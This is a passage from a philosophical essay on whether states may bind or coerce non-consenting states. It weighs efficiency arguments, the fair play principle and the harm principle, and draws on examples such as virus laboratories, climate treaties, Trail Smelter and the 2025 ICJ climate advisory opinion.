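Guzman overstates his case when he writes that states can adopt only changes that benefit every affected state. A state that stays outside a treaty is not bound by it, but it cannot stop others from joining. By his own count, 156 states had joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines without the United States. Requiring consent does not prevent every harmful agreement either. Guzman notes that the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, all consented to its practices, which harm most other countries.

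A refusal blocks a beneficial change only if the change depends on what the refusing state does. If nine states can supply most of a summed good, one small holdout does little harm. Guzman's argument is strongest for weakest-link goods, but some goods that look summed are partly weakest-link. Ginsburg (2014), in *From Contract to Status*, gives the example of a climate deal between China and the United States. Factories might move to countries with weaker rules, so that emissions rise there as they fall in China and the United States.

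### Whether a larger total justifies the loss

Even if the nine do need the tenth state and the figures are right, the nine must still explain why it should lose 5 so that they can gain 90. Guzman points out that hardly anyone wants to require unanimity inside a country, where it would let a tiny group block any law. Legislatures routinely impose losses on people who voted against them.

A defender of majority rule could add that losses even out over many decisions. If the ten states take turns losing, each gains 10 in nine decisions out of ten and loses 5 in the other, an average gain of 8.5 per decision. A state that did not know which decisions it would lose would have good reason to accept majority rule in advance. But a country whose economy depends on an activity the others want to stop may lose every time. Elections, courts and welfare payments give persistent losers some protection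 within a country, but international institutions offer much less.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf held that good results alone can justify a measure only if it leaves nobody worse off. Under this limit, good results could not justify imposing the uncompensated loss of 5. Scharpf later relaxed the limit, especially for law made by judges in the European Union (EU), according to *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch 2014), a study of how far states have moved away from consent.

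It matters a great deal whether the nine actually pay. If they bind the tenth state and give it 6, they force it into a deal that leaves it better off, much as a government takes land for a railway and pays the owner. The tenth state can still complain that others decided for it, but not that they made it poorer. If the nine could have paid but do not, the tenth state loses 5 and receives nothing.

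Guzman does not make payment a condition. He is willing for some countries to bear burdens so that others benefit, and he sees it as an advantage that his proposal would make it harder for reluctant states to demand a payoff. Making this harder is reasonable when a state is holding out for 47.5, but much less reasonable when it is asking for its 5 back.

Some losses may deserve no compensation. The Kaldor-Hicks test measures gains and losses from the status quo, even if the status quo is unjust. If closing the virus laboratories costs their government 5, the neighbours could pay it 6, but they would be paying it to stop endangering them, and other governments might open laboratories to collect the same payment. Whether the neighbours owe it anything depends on whether it was entitled to impose that risk on them, which cannot be determined by adding up gains and losses.

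### Who measures the gains

In the example, everyone's gains and losses are known, but in practice someone has to estimate them, usually in money. Guzman describes patent policy as a trade-off between rewarding innovation and giving people access to what innovators produce. If gains and losses are measured by what people would pay, a drug company's extra revenue counts in full, while the loss to a patient who cannot afford the drug hardly counts.

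The philosopher Eric Mack raises a similar difficulty for taxation. In a passage quoted in *Friday Philosophy*, a column from the libertarian Mises Institute, he observes that tax assessors would have to know what charge would leave each person better off after receiving the public good. Consent avoids the need for such estimates because, as *Public Goods and the Justification for the State* points out, people who sign a conditional contract show that they want the good at that price. The reviewer also warns that once a government can make everyone pay, people will lobby for private benefits and call them public goods.

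If the tenth state's consent isn't required, the other nine have an interest in underestimating its loss, while the tenth has an interest in exaggerating it. An impartial assessor could help, but a state that rejects the rule may also reject the assessor.

### Schmidtz's objection

The Kaldor-Hicks test also gives almost the same result for free riders and objectors. In the earlier case of ten states, a contributor gives up 3 and provides 1 to every state, itself included. If the other nine contribute, a free rider that joins them loses 2, going from 9 to 7, and the others gain 9 in total, for a net gain of 7. The objector, which values each contribution at only 0.2, loses 2.8, going from 1.8 to minus 1, and the others again gain 9, for a net gain of 6.2. The test therefore supports making both states contribute, although only the free rider wants the scheme.

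Schmidtz thought that honest objectors were the central difficulty in coercing people to provide public goods. He wrote that pointing to the efficiency of coercing them "does not even begin to discharge the burden of proof". In his dissertation, *Public goods and the justification of political authority*, Schmidtz (1988) argued that in the simple models theorists use, contracts could supply public goods about as efficiently as coercion. Real cases are messier, which may make coercion necessary but also makes it harder to justify.

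He also distinguished two ways to defend an institution. A *teleological* justification appeals to what the institution achieves, and an *emergent* justification appeals to how it came about. Guzman's argument is teleological, since it recommends binding rules for their results. A state that says it never agreed is objecting to how the rules came about, and raising the estimated gain from 85 to 95 does not answer that objection.

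### Rules that already bind without consent

In some areas, states already make rules for one another without each state's consent. Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, studied obligations that bind members of a treaty or international organisation even though they have not accepted those particular obligations. At the International Monetary Fund, for example, three-fifths of the members, with 85 percent of the votes, can adopt certain amendments that bind all members.

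His most dramatic case is Resolution 1373. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, all 15 members of the UN Security Council voted to require every UN member to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. They took the core of the resolution from a treaty that only four states had ratified, and they set up a committee to monitor compliance.

Opinio Juris' *Andrew Guzman on the Problem of Consent in International Law* suggests that states could be said to have agreed, by joining the UN, to be bound by rules they never specifically accepted. Helfer doubts that such advance consent makes much difference in practice, because a government that never accepted a particular rule can still decide not to obey it. Voluntary treaties leave too many states outside, which he calls a *participation deficit*. Binding those states anyway can worsen the *compliance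 deficit*, since they have more reason to ignore the rule.

Helfer argues that this trade-off disappears when each state wants to comply as long as the others do. He thinks terrorism is largely a problem of this kind, with a weakest-link structure. When the goal is to protect the global environment, each state still gains by leaving the effort to others, so a binding rule needs to be backed by outside pressure or linked benefits. He expects states to comply only rarely with human rights rulings they did not accept. Declaring a state bound therefore works best when the state would comply if it trusted the others to do so, and changes little when it has a strong reason of its own to refuse.

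Krisch asked whether international law was moving away from consent, and examined antitrust (the law against cartels and monopolies), climate change and terrorism financing. He found that international law had kept much of its consensual character, but that states increasingly bypassed it through informal bodies and unilateral action, often with a few powerful states in charge. There is no worldwide antitrust treaty. Since 1945, American courts have applied American antitrust law to conduct abroad that affects the American market, and the EU does much the same. The EU also brought international flights into its emissions-trading scheme, then suspended the requirement for flights to and from other continents after foreign governments protested.

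When states act without requiring consent, those with large markets often make the decisions, and they also weigh the gains and losses. This differs from the majority rule that some critics of consent hope for.

Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, are less troubled by this because they think consent never restrained powerful states much. They cite the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who likened most states' consent to a computer user clicking "I Agree" on Microsoft's terms. They suspect that if powerful states now have to act openly, others can demand reasons and a hearing, but they give little evidence for this gain in accountability. They also doubt that the trend away from consent will last, since even the strongest states need treaties for problems such as climate change and deep-sea mining. And if weak states' consent was never free, that is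 as much a reason to protect it better as to do without it.

Guzman wants international organisations to issue more non-binding guidelines and recommendations, and other states to press reluctant ones to follow them. He does not propose coercion. Even his own proposal worries him a little, because international organisations can pursue their own agendas and reversing their mistakes normally requires unanimity.

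His argument gives the nine states a strong reason to want the tenth state bound by the rule, and to want someone able to enforce it. It does not give them a right to bind the tenth state, just as a town's need for a hospital does not entitle the neighbours to seize a field. To establish that right, they would have to show that the tenth state owes them its cooperation or wrongs them by refusing. Klosko criticised Schmidtz for leaving out moral principles, such as gratitude and fair play, that might create such an obligation.

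## Fair play: whether benefiting creates an enforceable debt

When states close laboratories and pay inspectors under a treaty, a state that refuses to join also enjoys the lower risk of a pandemic. The members can complain that it benefits from their efforts without contributing. Under the *fair play principle*, those who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe their share of its burdens. If the principle holds for states, a free rider can owe a share of the burdens of a treaty it never signed.

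### What Hart and Rawls proposed

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out the principle in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). When people restrict their liberty by running a joint enterprise according to rules, he argued, those who have obeyed the rules have "a right to a similar submission" from those who have benefited (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Beneficiaries owe the same restraint that the other participants have shown, and they owe it to those participants, not to a ruler.

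John Rawls gave a fuller version in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964). The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy*, presents it as building on Hart's. Rawls supposed a just scheme that benefits everyone in it but works only if everyone or nearly everyone cooperates. Cooperating requires each person to give up something or accept some limit on their liberty, yet a person could enjoy at least part of the benefit without cooperating. Rawls held that anyone who accepts the benefits of such a scheme owes a fair share of the work.

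The scheme must be just, since people can also cooperate for bad ends. When oil exporters agree to cut output, each gives something up, and an exporter outside the agreement may enjoy the higher price while pumping as much as before. That exporter owes the cartel nothing if the cartel is cheating the world's buyers.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls no longer thought fair play explains why citizens must obey the law. He limited the principle to people who have voluntarily accepted an institution's benefits or taken advantage of its opportunities. Most citizens cannot avoid the benefits their state provides, so it is hard to say they have accepted them.

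### Benefits nobody asked for

Robert Nozick attacked Hart's principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example that the Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society* reproduces. Some neighbours find a public address system and assign each of 365 adults a day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. One of these adults never asked for the broadcasts, but she has sometimes opened her window to listen and has enjoyed them. Nozick thinks she may still decline when her turn comes after 138 days.

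One reason is that she may think a year of entertainment is not worth a day of her time, and would rather have neither. A defender of fair play can exempt objectors like her by requiring that the benefit to each person exceed the burden. Nozick did not think this was enough. He also imagined people who throw books into houses and then demand payment. A book may be worth more than the price, but the householder has not bought it. If unrequested benefits created debts, a rich country could build a defence against asteroids and demand payment from every other country.

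Simmons therefore distinguishes accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. Accepting a benefit can bind even someone who explicitly refused to take part. Suppose a man opposes digging a neighbourhood well, refuses to help, and then draws water from it at night. He owes a share of the work because he chose to take the water, even though he never consented to the scheme.

Unlike the man who had to walk to the well, people receive a stable climate without doing anything. When people cannot refuse a good, free riders and bystanders receive it in the same way, so acceptance has to depend on the recipient's attitude. Finley (2021), in *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, finds three conditions for acceptance in Simmons's account: recipients must know that the benefit comes from other people's cooperation, must not regard it as forced on them, and must think it worth what they have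 to contribute in return.

Under these conditions, the free rider in the earlier ten-state example owes its contribution, because it knows who supplies the good and values the good at more than its share of the cost. The objector owes nothing. This result is attractive, but it makes the duty depend on an attitude that a government can easily misreport.

### Debts without acceptance

Other philosophers think Simmons excuses beneficiaries too easily. They cite cases like a village that needs a fence against tigers. The villagers can't build a fence that protects only those who asked for it, whereas Nozick's book-throwers could have supplied books only to people who agreed to buy them.

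Klosko bases the debt on the importance of the good. He calls some goods, such as security and a clean environment, "presumptively beneficial" because everyone needs them for an acceptable life. *A Liberal Proposal to Justify State Authority* (Tskhadaia, 2024) reconstructs his argument in three steps. Normally an exchange is fair if both sides can judge the terms for themselves and act on their judgment. When nobody can refuse a good, people can judge the terms but cannot act on their judgment, so this test cannot settle whether the exchange is fair. Someone then has to apply an objective standard of fairness, and recipients owe the share it assigns them. The public address system creates no such debt because people can live well without it.

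Tskhadaia objects that Klosko needs a view of what is good for people regardless of what they want, which a libertarian will reject, and that fair play would then become a natural duty to support valuable goods. This seems only partly right, because Klosko holds that people owe a debt only if they personally receive the good, while a natural duty could also fall on people who receive nothing. But the objection does expose the weak point in Klosko's argument when the debtors are states. Nearly every government agrees that its people need protection from pandemics, but governments disagree about whether a particular treaty provides it without unreasonable burdens, and a list of indispensable goods cannot resolve that disagreement.

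Garrett Cullity argues that free riders claim an unfair privilege, even if this harms nobody. He extends the argument to some goods that people cannot avoid receiving. If the villagers deliberated in good faith and none asked for special treatment, each would have to accept a requirement to help with the fence. Refusing to help is therefore unfair, even though nobody chose the protection.

The main objection is that standards of reasonable cooperation apply only among people who want to cooperate. A villager who never wanted to deliberate can therefore say that the others cannot use those standards to prove that he must join. This objection is less convincing from a government that trades with its neighbours and sits in the United Nations, but such a government can still reply that it joined those arrangements and not this one.

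Richard Arneson keeps Hart's structure but drops the requirement that people accept the benefit when nobody can be excluded from it or decline it. His 2013 version, which Finley quotes, requires the scheme to be just and mutually advantageous, and it applies at least when a refusal to contribute burdens those who cooperate. This happens when a treaty's members split a fixed bill for inspectors. If the bill is 90 and one of ten states refuses to pay, the others owe 10 each instead of 9.

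Simmons has a counterexample to views like Arneson's. A village's wells are running dry, and a resident whom Finley calls Will is about to dig a deeper well for his family. The day before he starts, his neighbours divert a river into a trench that runs through the only place where he could have dug. The trench gives him water worth far more than a share of its upkeep. Simmons thinks Will owes nothing, because his neighbours took away the option he preferred.

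Finley replies with an example in which fresh water is worth 50 to everyone. For Will, getting it from a well would add another 50, while getting it from the trench adds only 25. The trench therefore gives him 75, and the well would have given him 100. Finley subtracts this loss of 25 from the trench's value to Will, which leaves 50, half of what his neighbours get. If they each contribute 2 to the upkeep, Will should contribute 1.

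The calculation assumes that Will would otherwise have had no water. Compared with the well he was about to dig, the trench leaves him 25 worse off, not counting the cost of digging the well. Finley concedes that it remains hard to decide which alternative to compare a scheme with.

### Whether a state can accept a benefit

Lefkowitz (2011), in *The Principle of Fairness and States' Duty to Obey International Law*, adopts Simmons's demanding version of the principle and argues that states can satisfy it. He concludes that many existing states have accepted the benefits of international law and so have a moral duty to obey it.

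Because a state cannot itself hold beliefs, Lefkowitz looks to the officials who act for it. A state accepts a benefit when the relevant officials think it outweighs the burdens on their state. They need not like every rule. For example, they may think that a ban on trading some narcotic costs their country money, and still judge that their country gains more from other states' obedience to international law than it loses by obeying.

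For Lefkowitz, whether a state owes a debt of fair play depends on what its officials believe about the scheme's value, whether or not they are right. A government that honestly but foolishly thinks a scheme worthless owes it nothing. He makes an exception where failing to contribute necessarily violates other people's basic rights, but then the duty comes from those rights and would exist even if the state received no benefit.

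The duty to obey the law that Lefkowitz defends does not require a holdout to follow the virus treaty, because the treaty places no legal requirement on a state that has not joined. To show that the holdout has an obligation, its neighbours would have to apply fair play directly to the treaty. Lefkowitz allows something like this for benefits that members can withhold. A state that tries to get those benefits might have a moral but not a legal obligation to follow the treaty.

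Finley doubts that states have the attitudes this account needs. In 2013, more than 300 people died when a boat carrying migrants sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa. Italy's navy began rescue patrols and later asked the rest of the European Union to help with the cost. Finley simplifies the case by supposing that the patrols also strengthened border control, that this benefited every member, and that the benefit was worth more than the patrols cost. Other members then seem to owe Italy a contribution. But on Lefkowitz's view, they owe it only if their officials thought the benefit worth the price.

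It can be impossible to tell whether a state believes a scheme is worthwhile. Legislators may vote for it to repay a favour or to please a powerful committee chair. If a hundred of them vote for it for a hundred incompatible reasons, the state has acted, but Finley sees no coherent belief to attribute to it. Lefkowitz recognised the problem of mixed motives, but replied that officials can also agree about burdens and benefits. He added that most of them probably think international schemes worthwhile, since the burdens of participating are small and the benefits are large. Finley answers that the duty would then lapse as the burdens grew, just when others most needed to appeal to it.

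Finley proposes to measure a state's benefit by its well-being, which matters only as far as it serves the well-being of its people. This removes the need to determine what officials think, but an outsider could then say that a treaty benefits a country even when its elected government sincerely disagrees. To prevent this, Lefkowitz insists that a state must accept the benefit, because he thinks this requirement protects a people's right to govern itself.

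A government's conduct is sometimes good evidence of what it thinks. If it campaigned for the virus treaty, praised the results and then refused to pay for inspectors, its neighbours can reasonably conclude that it values the benefit. A government that opposed the treaty from the start and prepared its own defences against a pandemic looks much more like an objector.

Lefkowitz later defended a different basis for the duty. In a 2023 chapter, he argues that states must obey international law if and only if doing so lets them achieve more justice than they would by following their own judgment. On this view, the duty does not depend on whether officials think the law benefits their state.

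### Poor, excluded and dissenting states

The objector in the ten-state example could be a poor state that gets only about 2 from the scheme. It would lose by paying the full 3, so it wouldn't owe that much under any version of fair play that requires a net benefit. But it may still be wrong to pay nothing. Each of the other nine pays 3 and receives about 10. At that rate, the poor state would owe about 0.6, and it would still be more than 1 better off than with no scheme.

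Charging states in proportion to their benefit can also be unjust. A low-lying island gains more from a stable climate than a mountainous country does, so it would owe more, however poor it is. Finley makes an exception that removes much of this problem. If a city pollutes its neighbour's air and then cleans it up, the neighbour benefits but owes nothing, because the city is only repairing a wrong. A poor country that has emitted little can likewise argue that it owes nothing for rich countries' emission cuts. This argument does not apply to a programme to eradicate a natural disease, because none of the members caused the disease.

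Neither Hart nor Rawls requires a beneficiary to have helped write the rules. In one of Finley's examples, three friends build a trench for fresh water while a fourth is out of town, and when he returns and benefits from it, he owes a share of the upkeep. Being shut out is different from being away, however, because states that keep a country out of the negotiations can more easily shift costs onto it. If the terms are clearly unjust, that country has no duty to comply with them, and Lefkowitz thinks this is so even for a state that has signed.

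Even if the terms are fair, excluding a country from the deliberations weakens Cullity's kind of argument. The members can hardly tell a country what it would have accepted in good-faith deliberation when they refused to deliberate with it. They could fix this by reopening the terms. Lefkowitz also notes that states with small diplomatic corps may be unable to keep track of every new rule or keep objecting to it. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they accept the benefits on the members' terms.

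A third state might have preferred a worldwide tax on emissions to the quotas that the members adopted. Its complaint resembles Will's, but unlike Will, who could have dug his well alone, no state can stabilise the climate by itself. Simmons allows that a person takes unfair advantage if he prefers the scheme both to providing the good himself and to doing without it. A state that likes quotas less than a tax but more than no scheme at all fits this description, as long as it does not regard the quotas as forced on it.

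Finley calls a party that benefits from a scheme but would have preferred a different one a "reluctant beneficiary". It owes something, but less than a party that got the scheme it wanted. If a significantly more efficient scheme was available, the members' scheme may create no debts at all. A tax that most states had already rejected does not count as available, because the members' quotas did not take that option away. Since reluctant beneficiaries owe less, every state also has a reason to say that it would have preferred another scheme.

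### From owing a share to being made to pay

Even if a state owes a share, the members still need to show that they may take it by force. Hart thought this followed easily, because he believed that having a right against someone includes a justification for limiting that person's freedom. Nozick denied that being owed an obligation automatically gives someone a right to enforce it. John Stuart Mill allowed society to compel people to bear their share of the common defence, but he also held that force is justified only to prevent harm, and many free riders harm nobody.

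The missing premise is that the good is important and unlikely to be produced without penalties. The villagers needed this premise before they could force anyone to help with the fence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who revived Hart's project, such as Klosko, think the important goods a state secures for its citizens meet this condition. For example, people plausibly cannot secure public order through voluntary contributions alone.

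This is harder to show when a treaty has a single holdout. In the ten-state example, each contributor's net gain is the number of contributors minus 3, so each gains 6 with nine contributors and 1 with four. The scheme is worth having with as many as six free riders, so the members cannot claim that they must coerce a single holdout to have the good at all. They can argue that tolerating one free rider will encourage others until the scheme collapses. That prediction may be true, but it needs evidence.

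Lefkowitz points out that enforcement assures those who cooperate that others will not take advantage of them, and he thinks this assurance helps to justify their duty to obey. His argument helps to explain why members should comply with a treaty that has penalties, but it does not show that members may impose those penalties on a state that never joined.

In *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority*, Tosi (2017) argues from fair play to authority in another way, stressing that members of a scheme must reciprocate specifically by submitting to its rules. If those rules include penalties for not paying, members seem to owe submission to the penalties too. A holdout will reply that it is not a member. If receiving a benefit is enough to make it one, Nozick's objection applies again, since the book-throwers could make everyone on the street a member.

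The size of the debt also limits what the members may do to collect it. The free rider in the example owes a contribution that costs it 3. A trade embargo that costs it 30 takes ten times what it owes, and the members receive little or none of that. They may add something to cover collection costs and deter others, but they may not ruin a country over a small unpaid debt.

The members may also be wrong about whether the holdout owes anything. Lefkowitz admits that when someone's judgment of a benefit looks deeply unreasonable, others may suspect that person of lying. He asks who must then prove that the debt exists, especially when the answer is used to justify coercion, but does not answer. If his view of honest mistakes is correct, a sincere objector owes nothing, so members have no debt to enforce by punishing one.

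### When there is no benefit to repay

Rawls's condition that "everyone, or nearly everyone" must cooperate covers two different situations. When a good needs nearly everyone's cooperation, one state can stay out and still enjoy it. But a weakest-link good needs every state to cooperate, so a single refusal means that no state receives a benefit it could owe anything for.

For the same reason, the principle cannot help to start a scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group's reluctance to cooperate could bring catastrophe on all its members even though none of them had done anything wrong. It suggests that real disasters that unfold over generations probably don't fit this description, because later generations can complain that earlier ones used up more than their share.

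The government that keeps its virus laboratories open benefits if the other eleven countries close theirs, because that makes everyone safer, including its own citizens. Under Hart's principle, it may owe the eleven the same restraint. But a country that never had such a laboratory and pays for no inspectors has given up nothing, so it has no fair-play claim against that government, even though an escaped virus would kill people there too.

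## Preventing harm: when staying outside endangers others

A country can complain that laboratories left open outside the virus treaty endanger its people, even if it has given up nothing for the treaty. Unlike a claim of fair play, this complaint also holds against a state that sincerely objects to the treaty, because its sincerity does not make its neighbours safer.

### Mill's two claims

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, a view known as the *harm principle*. Others may argue or plead with him for his own good, but they may not force him for that reason.

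Mill also thought society could compel people to do some things for others, such as giving evidence in court. In a later chapter, he added that everyone who receives society's protection "owes a return for the benefit". Part of that return is to bear a share, "fixed on some equitable principle", of the work and sacrifice of defending society and its members from injury.

Applied to states, the claim about shared defence is much weaker than the harm principle. It rests on benefits received, so it raises the same difficulties as fair play, and it assumes a society that protects its members and can set their shares. Mill himself urged more caution here, treating people's liability for doing harm as the rule and for failing to prevent it as the exception. He also accepted that enforcement is sometimes a mistake because it would do more damage than it prevents, as a war over a laboratory easily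 could.

Mill excluded what he called "backward states of society" from the harm principle and thought despotism legitimate there if it improved the people. A version of the principle for modern states has to drop this exception, or powerful countries could decide which others deserve its protection.

Preventing harm does not require the consent of whoever threatens it. Nobody asks an attacker to agree before stopping him, because his victim's right not to be attacked does not come from a contract between them. If defence needed the attacker's consent, the right would protect people only from those who already respected it. The neighbours of the government with the laboratories can likewise argue that, although it never joined the treaty, they may act to protect their citizens' lives, because their right to do so does not depend on a treaty.

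### Three neighbours

Suppose three men live on the same street. One refuses to help pay for a flood wall, another tips dye into a stream that everyone drinks from, and the third keeps explosives in his terraced house.

The man who won't pay for the wall does not flood anyone. If his house stood empty, the others would face the same river and the same bill. They may have a fair-play claim against him, but they do not need protection from him. If he cut through the riverbank to moor his boat, he would let the water in, and they could stop him.

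The dyer is already harming people. The others may make him either stop tipping dye into the stream or filter it until the water is safe, and they may also make him pay for the damage he has done. If a filter works, they have no right to close his workshop.

The man with the explosives has not hurt anyone and perhaps never will. But an accident would kill the families on both sides without warning, and no payment afterwards could make up for that. The families may force him to move the explosives to a safe store, and may check that he has. His explosives do not entitle them to make him pay for the flood wall as well.

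A government that has no laboratories and will not pay the inspectors fails to contribute to the public good, but it does not itself endanger other countries. A large emitter of greenhouse gases does harm other countries, though nearly two hundred states contribute to that harm. A government that keeps its virus laboratories open risks causing serious harm beyond its borders.

### Conditions on defensive force

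Philosophers have worked out the conditions for defensive force mainly for individuals, and these conditions apply to states only by analogy. The first is *liability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains that a person is liable to a harm when he has no right against it in the circumstances. Someone who tries to murder a rival out of jealousy, for example, is liable to defensive force, so he has no right to complain about it, claim compensation or fight back.

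It is less clear whether a government is liable if it honestly believes its virus research will save lives. Some philosophers think only blameworthy people are liable, which would exclude a government that studied the risks carefully and made a reasonable mistake. Jeff McMahan and Michael Otsuka think moral responsibility for the threat is enough. McMahan's example is a careful driver who loses control of a well-maintained car and is about to kill a pedestrian. She is not to blame, but she chose an activity she knew was risky, so McMahan thinks it is fairer for her to bear the harm than for the pedestrian to bear it. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) calls people like her "minimally responsible" threateners. He includes those who reasonably but wrongly believe that a risky activity will not wrongfully harm anyone, which describes the government well.

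Jonathan Quong disagrees about the driver. He thinks the overall benefits of careful driving justify the practice, so nobody has a right to have others refrain from it. The government could use the same defence, but it would have to show that its research offers enough benefit to justify the danger to everyone exposed, including people abroad.

The second condition is *necessity*, which requires defenders to choose the least harmful means available, although harm to a liable person counts for less than harm to anyone else. The chance of success also matters. If killing an attacker gives the victim a 90 percent chance of survival and breaking his arm gives only 10 percent, killing him is probably necessary. If breaking his arm gives 70 percent, perhaps killing him is not necessary. States that reject an offer of joint inspections have a poor claim that they had to bomb the laboratories, just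 as a victim who destroys his own stun gun has a poor claim that he had to shoot.

Force must also be *proportionate*. Nobody may kill to prevent a slap, even if nothing else would prevent it. Harming bystanders is much harder to justify than harming a liable attacker, and the good achieved must be considerably greater than the harm. McMahan argues in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that a victim should break a threatener's arm rather than cause a smaller injury to a bystander. Applied to states, this reasoning favours seizing laboratory equipment over imposing an embargo that puts shopkeepers out of work. It also counts heavily against any attack on a laboratory that might release the virus.

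Criminal law traditionally adds that the attack must be imminent. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) recommends abandoning this requirement because it forbids force even when force is the victim's only possible defence. The argument is persuasive for dangers that give no warning. A virus may leave a laboratory weeks before anyone notices, so a neighbouring state that waits until the threat is imminent will usually be too late.

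But the argument assumes that force is the only defence, which is hard to know about a distant threat. Within five years, the government might improve its laboratories, accept payment to close them or lose an election. Even if imminence is not a separate moral requirement, a long delay is good evidence that force is not yet necessary. The article also briefly discusses preventive war, which the law on armed force separately limits.

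### Hard cases

Sometimes nobody is responsible for the danger. In an example from Nozick, the wind blows a woman down a well, and she will crush the man trapped at the bottom unless he vaporises her with a ray gun. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that he may kill her, because she would otherwise violate his right not to be killed. Otsuka replied that the woman is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander is, so if the man may not kill a bystander to save himself, he may not kill her.

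The nearest equivalent among states is a country whose government has collapsed and left a laboratory unguarded. If its people are not liable, neighbouring states that send troops to secure the laboratory need a different justification, which philosophers call *lesser evil*. Sending troops may be justified on this ground, but only if it prevents far more harm than it causes. The people harmed keep their rights, and the neighbouring states should compensate them.

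A second difficulty is that a risk may never turn into harm. If a laboratory has a 1 percent chance of leaking each year, the chance of at least one leak in twenty years is about 18 percent. Neighbouring countries have to decide whether to act before anyone knows the outcome. Even if no leak occurs, as is likely, that would not show that the risk was acceptable or that the neighbours panicked. *On Liberty* allows a person to cross a dangerous bridge after a warning, because only he can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk to himself, but people in other countries have not chosen to accept the risk from the laboratory.

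Liability also depends on what the government could foresee. McMahan does not think a man is liable if a terrorist has secretly wired a bomb to his phone, because he has no reason to suspect that a call could kill anyone. A government that has read reports of earlier leaks cannot claim the same ignorance. Even so, a small risk may justify demanding better seals and outside inspection without justifying an air strike. These judgments are harder when governments disagree about the probability of harm.

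Each party adds only a little to the harm of climate change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who holds his victim down in a bath while 110 paid helpers each pour in a litre of water. A hundred litres are enough to drown the victim, so no single helper makes a difference. It still seems permissible for the victim to kill a helper if he must to escape.

The example shows that a small contribution is not a complete excuse. But if the victim's only defence were to stop helpers from pouring, he would have to stop eleven of them to survive, and stopping one would achieve nothing. Similarly, forcing one medium-sized country to cut its emissions would not stabilise the climate. Coercion would help only as part of an effort that restrained enough other emitters, including the coercing states. The helpers also knew they were taking part in a murder, whereas most emissions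 come from ordinary activities such as generating electricity, manufacturing, transport and farming.

Self-defence is also harder to apply when nearly everyone contributes to the harm, because many parties can claim it at once. Milgrim (2026), in *Geoengineering as Defensive War*, argues that climate change is an unjust war on the countries it may destroy, or is morally close to one. Those countries might defend themselves by spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. This would be fairly cheap and could work within years. Sulphate from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about half a degree over the following year.

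But the spraying might also worsen droughts elsewhere, and a country that suffered one could claim self-defence against the sprayers. Milgrim concludes that just war theory needs revision, because it was developed around identifiable enemies and distinct hostilities. This difficulty is also a reason not to let each state decide for itself when climate harm justifies force.

Finally, the people who suffer from coercion may not have chosen their government's policy. If a dictator runs the laboratories, an embargo may cause shortages for subjects who had no say in the research. Even in a democracy, many citizens will have voted against the research, and one vote contributes almost nothing to it. Several philosophers think that even in an unjust war, civilians usually contribute too little to be liable to be killed.

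Most citizens are therefore bystanders, and harming them can be justified only as the lesser evil. Neighbours should first use measures aimed at the laboratories and the officials who run them. If those fail and the danger is grave enough, some harm to citizens may be justified, because an absolute ban on such harm would let any ruler protect a dangerous programme by hiding behind the population. Those who cause the harm should limit it and compensate for it where they can.

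### From Trail Smelter to the climate opinion

International law imposes a similar duty on states, whether or not they join a treaty. The leading early case concerned a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State. In 1930 the smelter released about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month. Canada and the United States agreed to submit the dispute to a tribunal.

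The 1941 decision in *Trail Smelter Arbitration* held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The injury must be serious, and the evidence for it must be "clear and convincing". The tribunal's scientists tracked the gas with balloons and aircraft and found that it often sank to the ground soon after sunrise, so cutting emissions early in the morning prevented much of the trouble. The tribunal then ordered permanent controls rather than closing the smelter. Canada had not disputed the general principle, which applied with or without an agreement to arbitrate, but the tribunal could rule only because the states had agreed to arbitration.

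In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held more broadly that a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. This rule could cover an escaped virus as well as fumes. In 1996 the court recognised that the duty to respect the environment extends to areas beyond any country's control.

In an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice applied the duty to prevent harm to greenhouse gas emissions. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm across a border and cannot apply to a cumulative, worldwide process. It held that a state must act even if its own emissions would be insignificant in isolation, because the danger comes from all emissions combined. The duty is one of *due diligence*, so a state must take the measures reasonably available to it but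 need not guarantee success. The more probable and serious the harm, the more the state must do. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay, and states may have to assess risks and consult others beforehand.

The opinion holds that this customary duty is the same for parties and non-parties to the climate treaties. A non-party that cooperates as fully as the parties do may be meeting the duty, but one that doesn't has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply. A state may be acting unlawfully if it fails to take appropriate action against greenhouse gas emissions, though emitting is not unlawful in itself. Even a state that has suffered no injury can demand that a violator stop, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

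An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment would. The consequences it lists for a violation are stopping the wrongful conduct, giving assurances against repeating it and repairing the damage, and they do not include armed force.

### Two objections

Nearly everything people do puts someone at risk. Aircraft can crash in other countries, and farms can breed new diseases. If every risk to others justified force, every country could legitimately coerce every other.

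The *Trail Smelter* tribunal considered earlier cases that suggest a limit. The Swiss canton of Solothurn sued its neighbour Aargau over a shooting range that endangered its territory. Switzerland's Federal Court stopped the shooting, then allowed it to resume once Aargau had made improvements. Solothurn wanted the danger removed completely. The court thought this went too far, because completely safe ranges existed only in mountain valleys and Aargau did not have to take more precautions near the border than in its interior. In an American case, Missouri complained that Illinois was polluting a shared river with sewage. The Supreme Court refused to intervene, partly because Missouri did the same.

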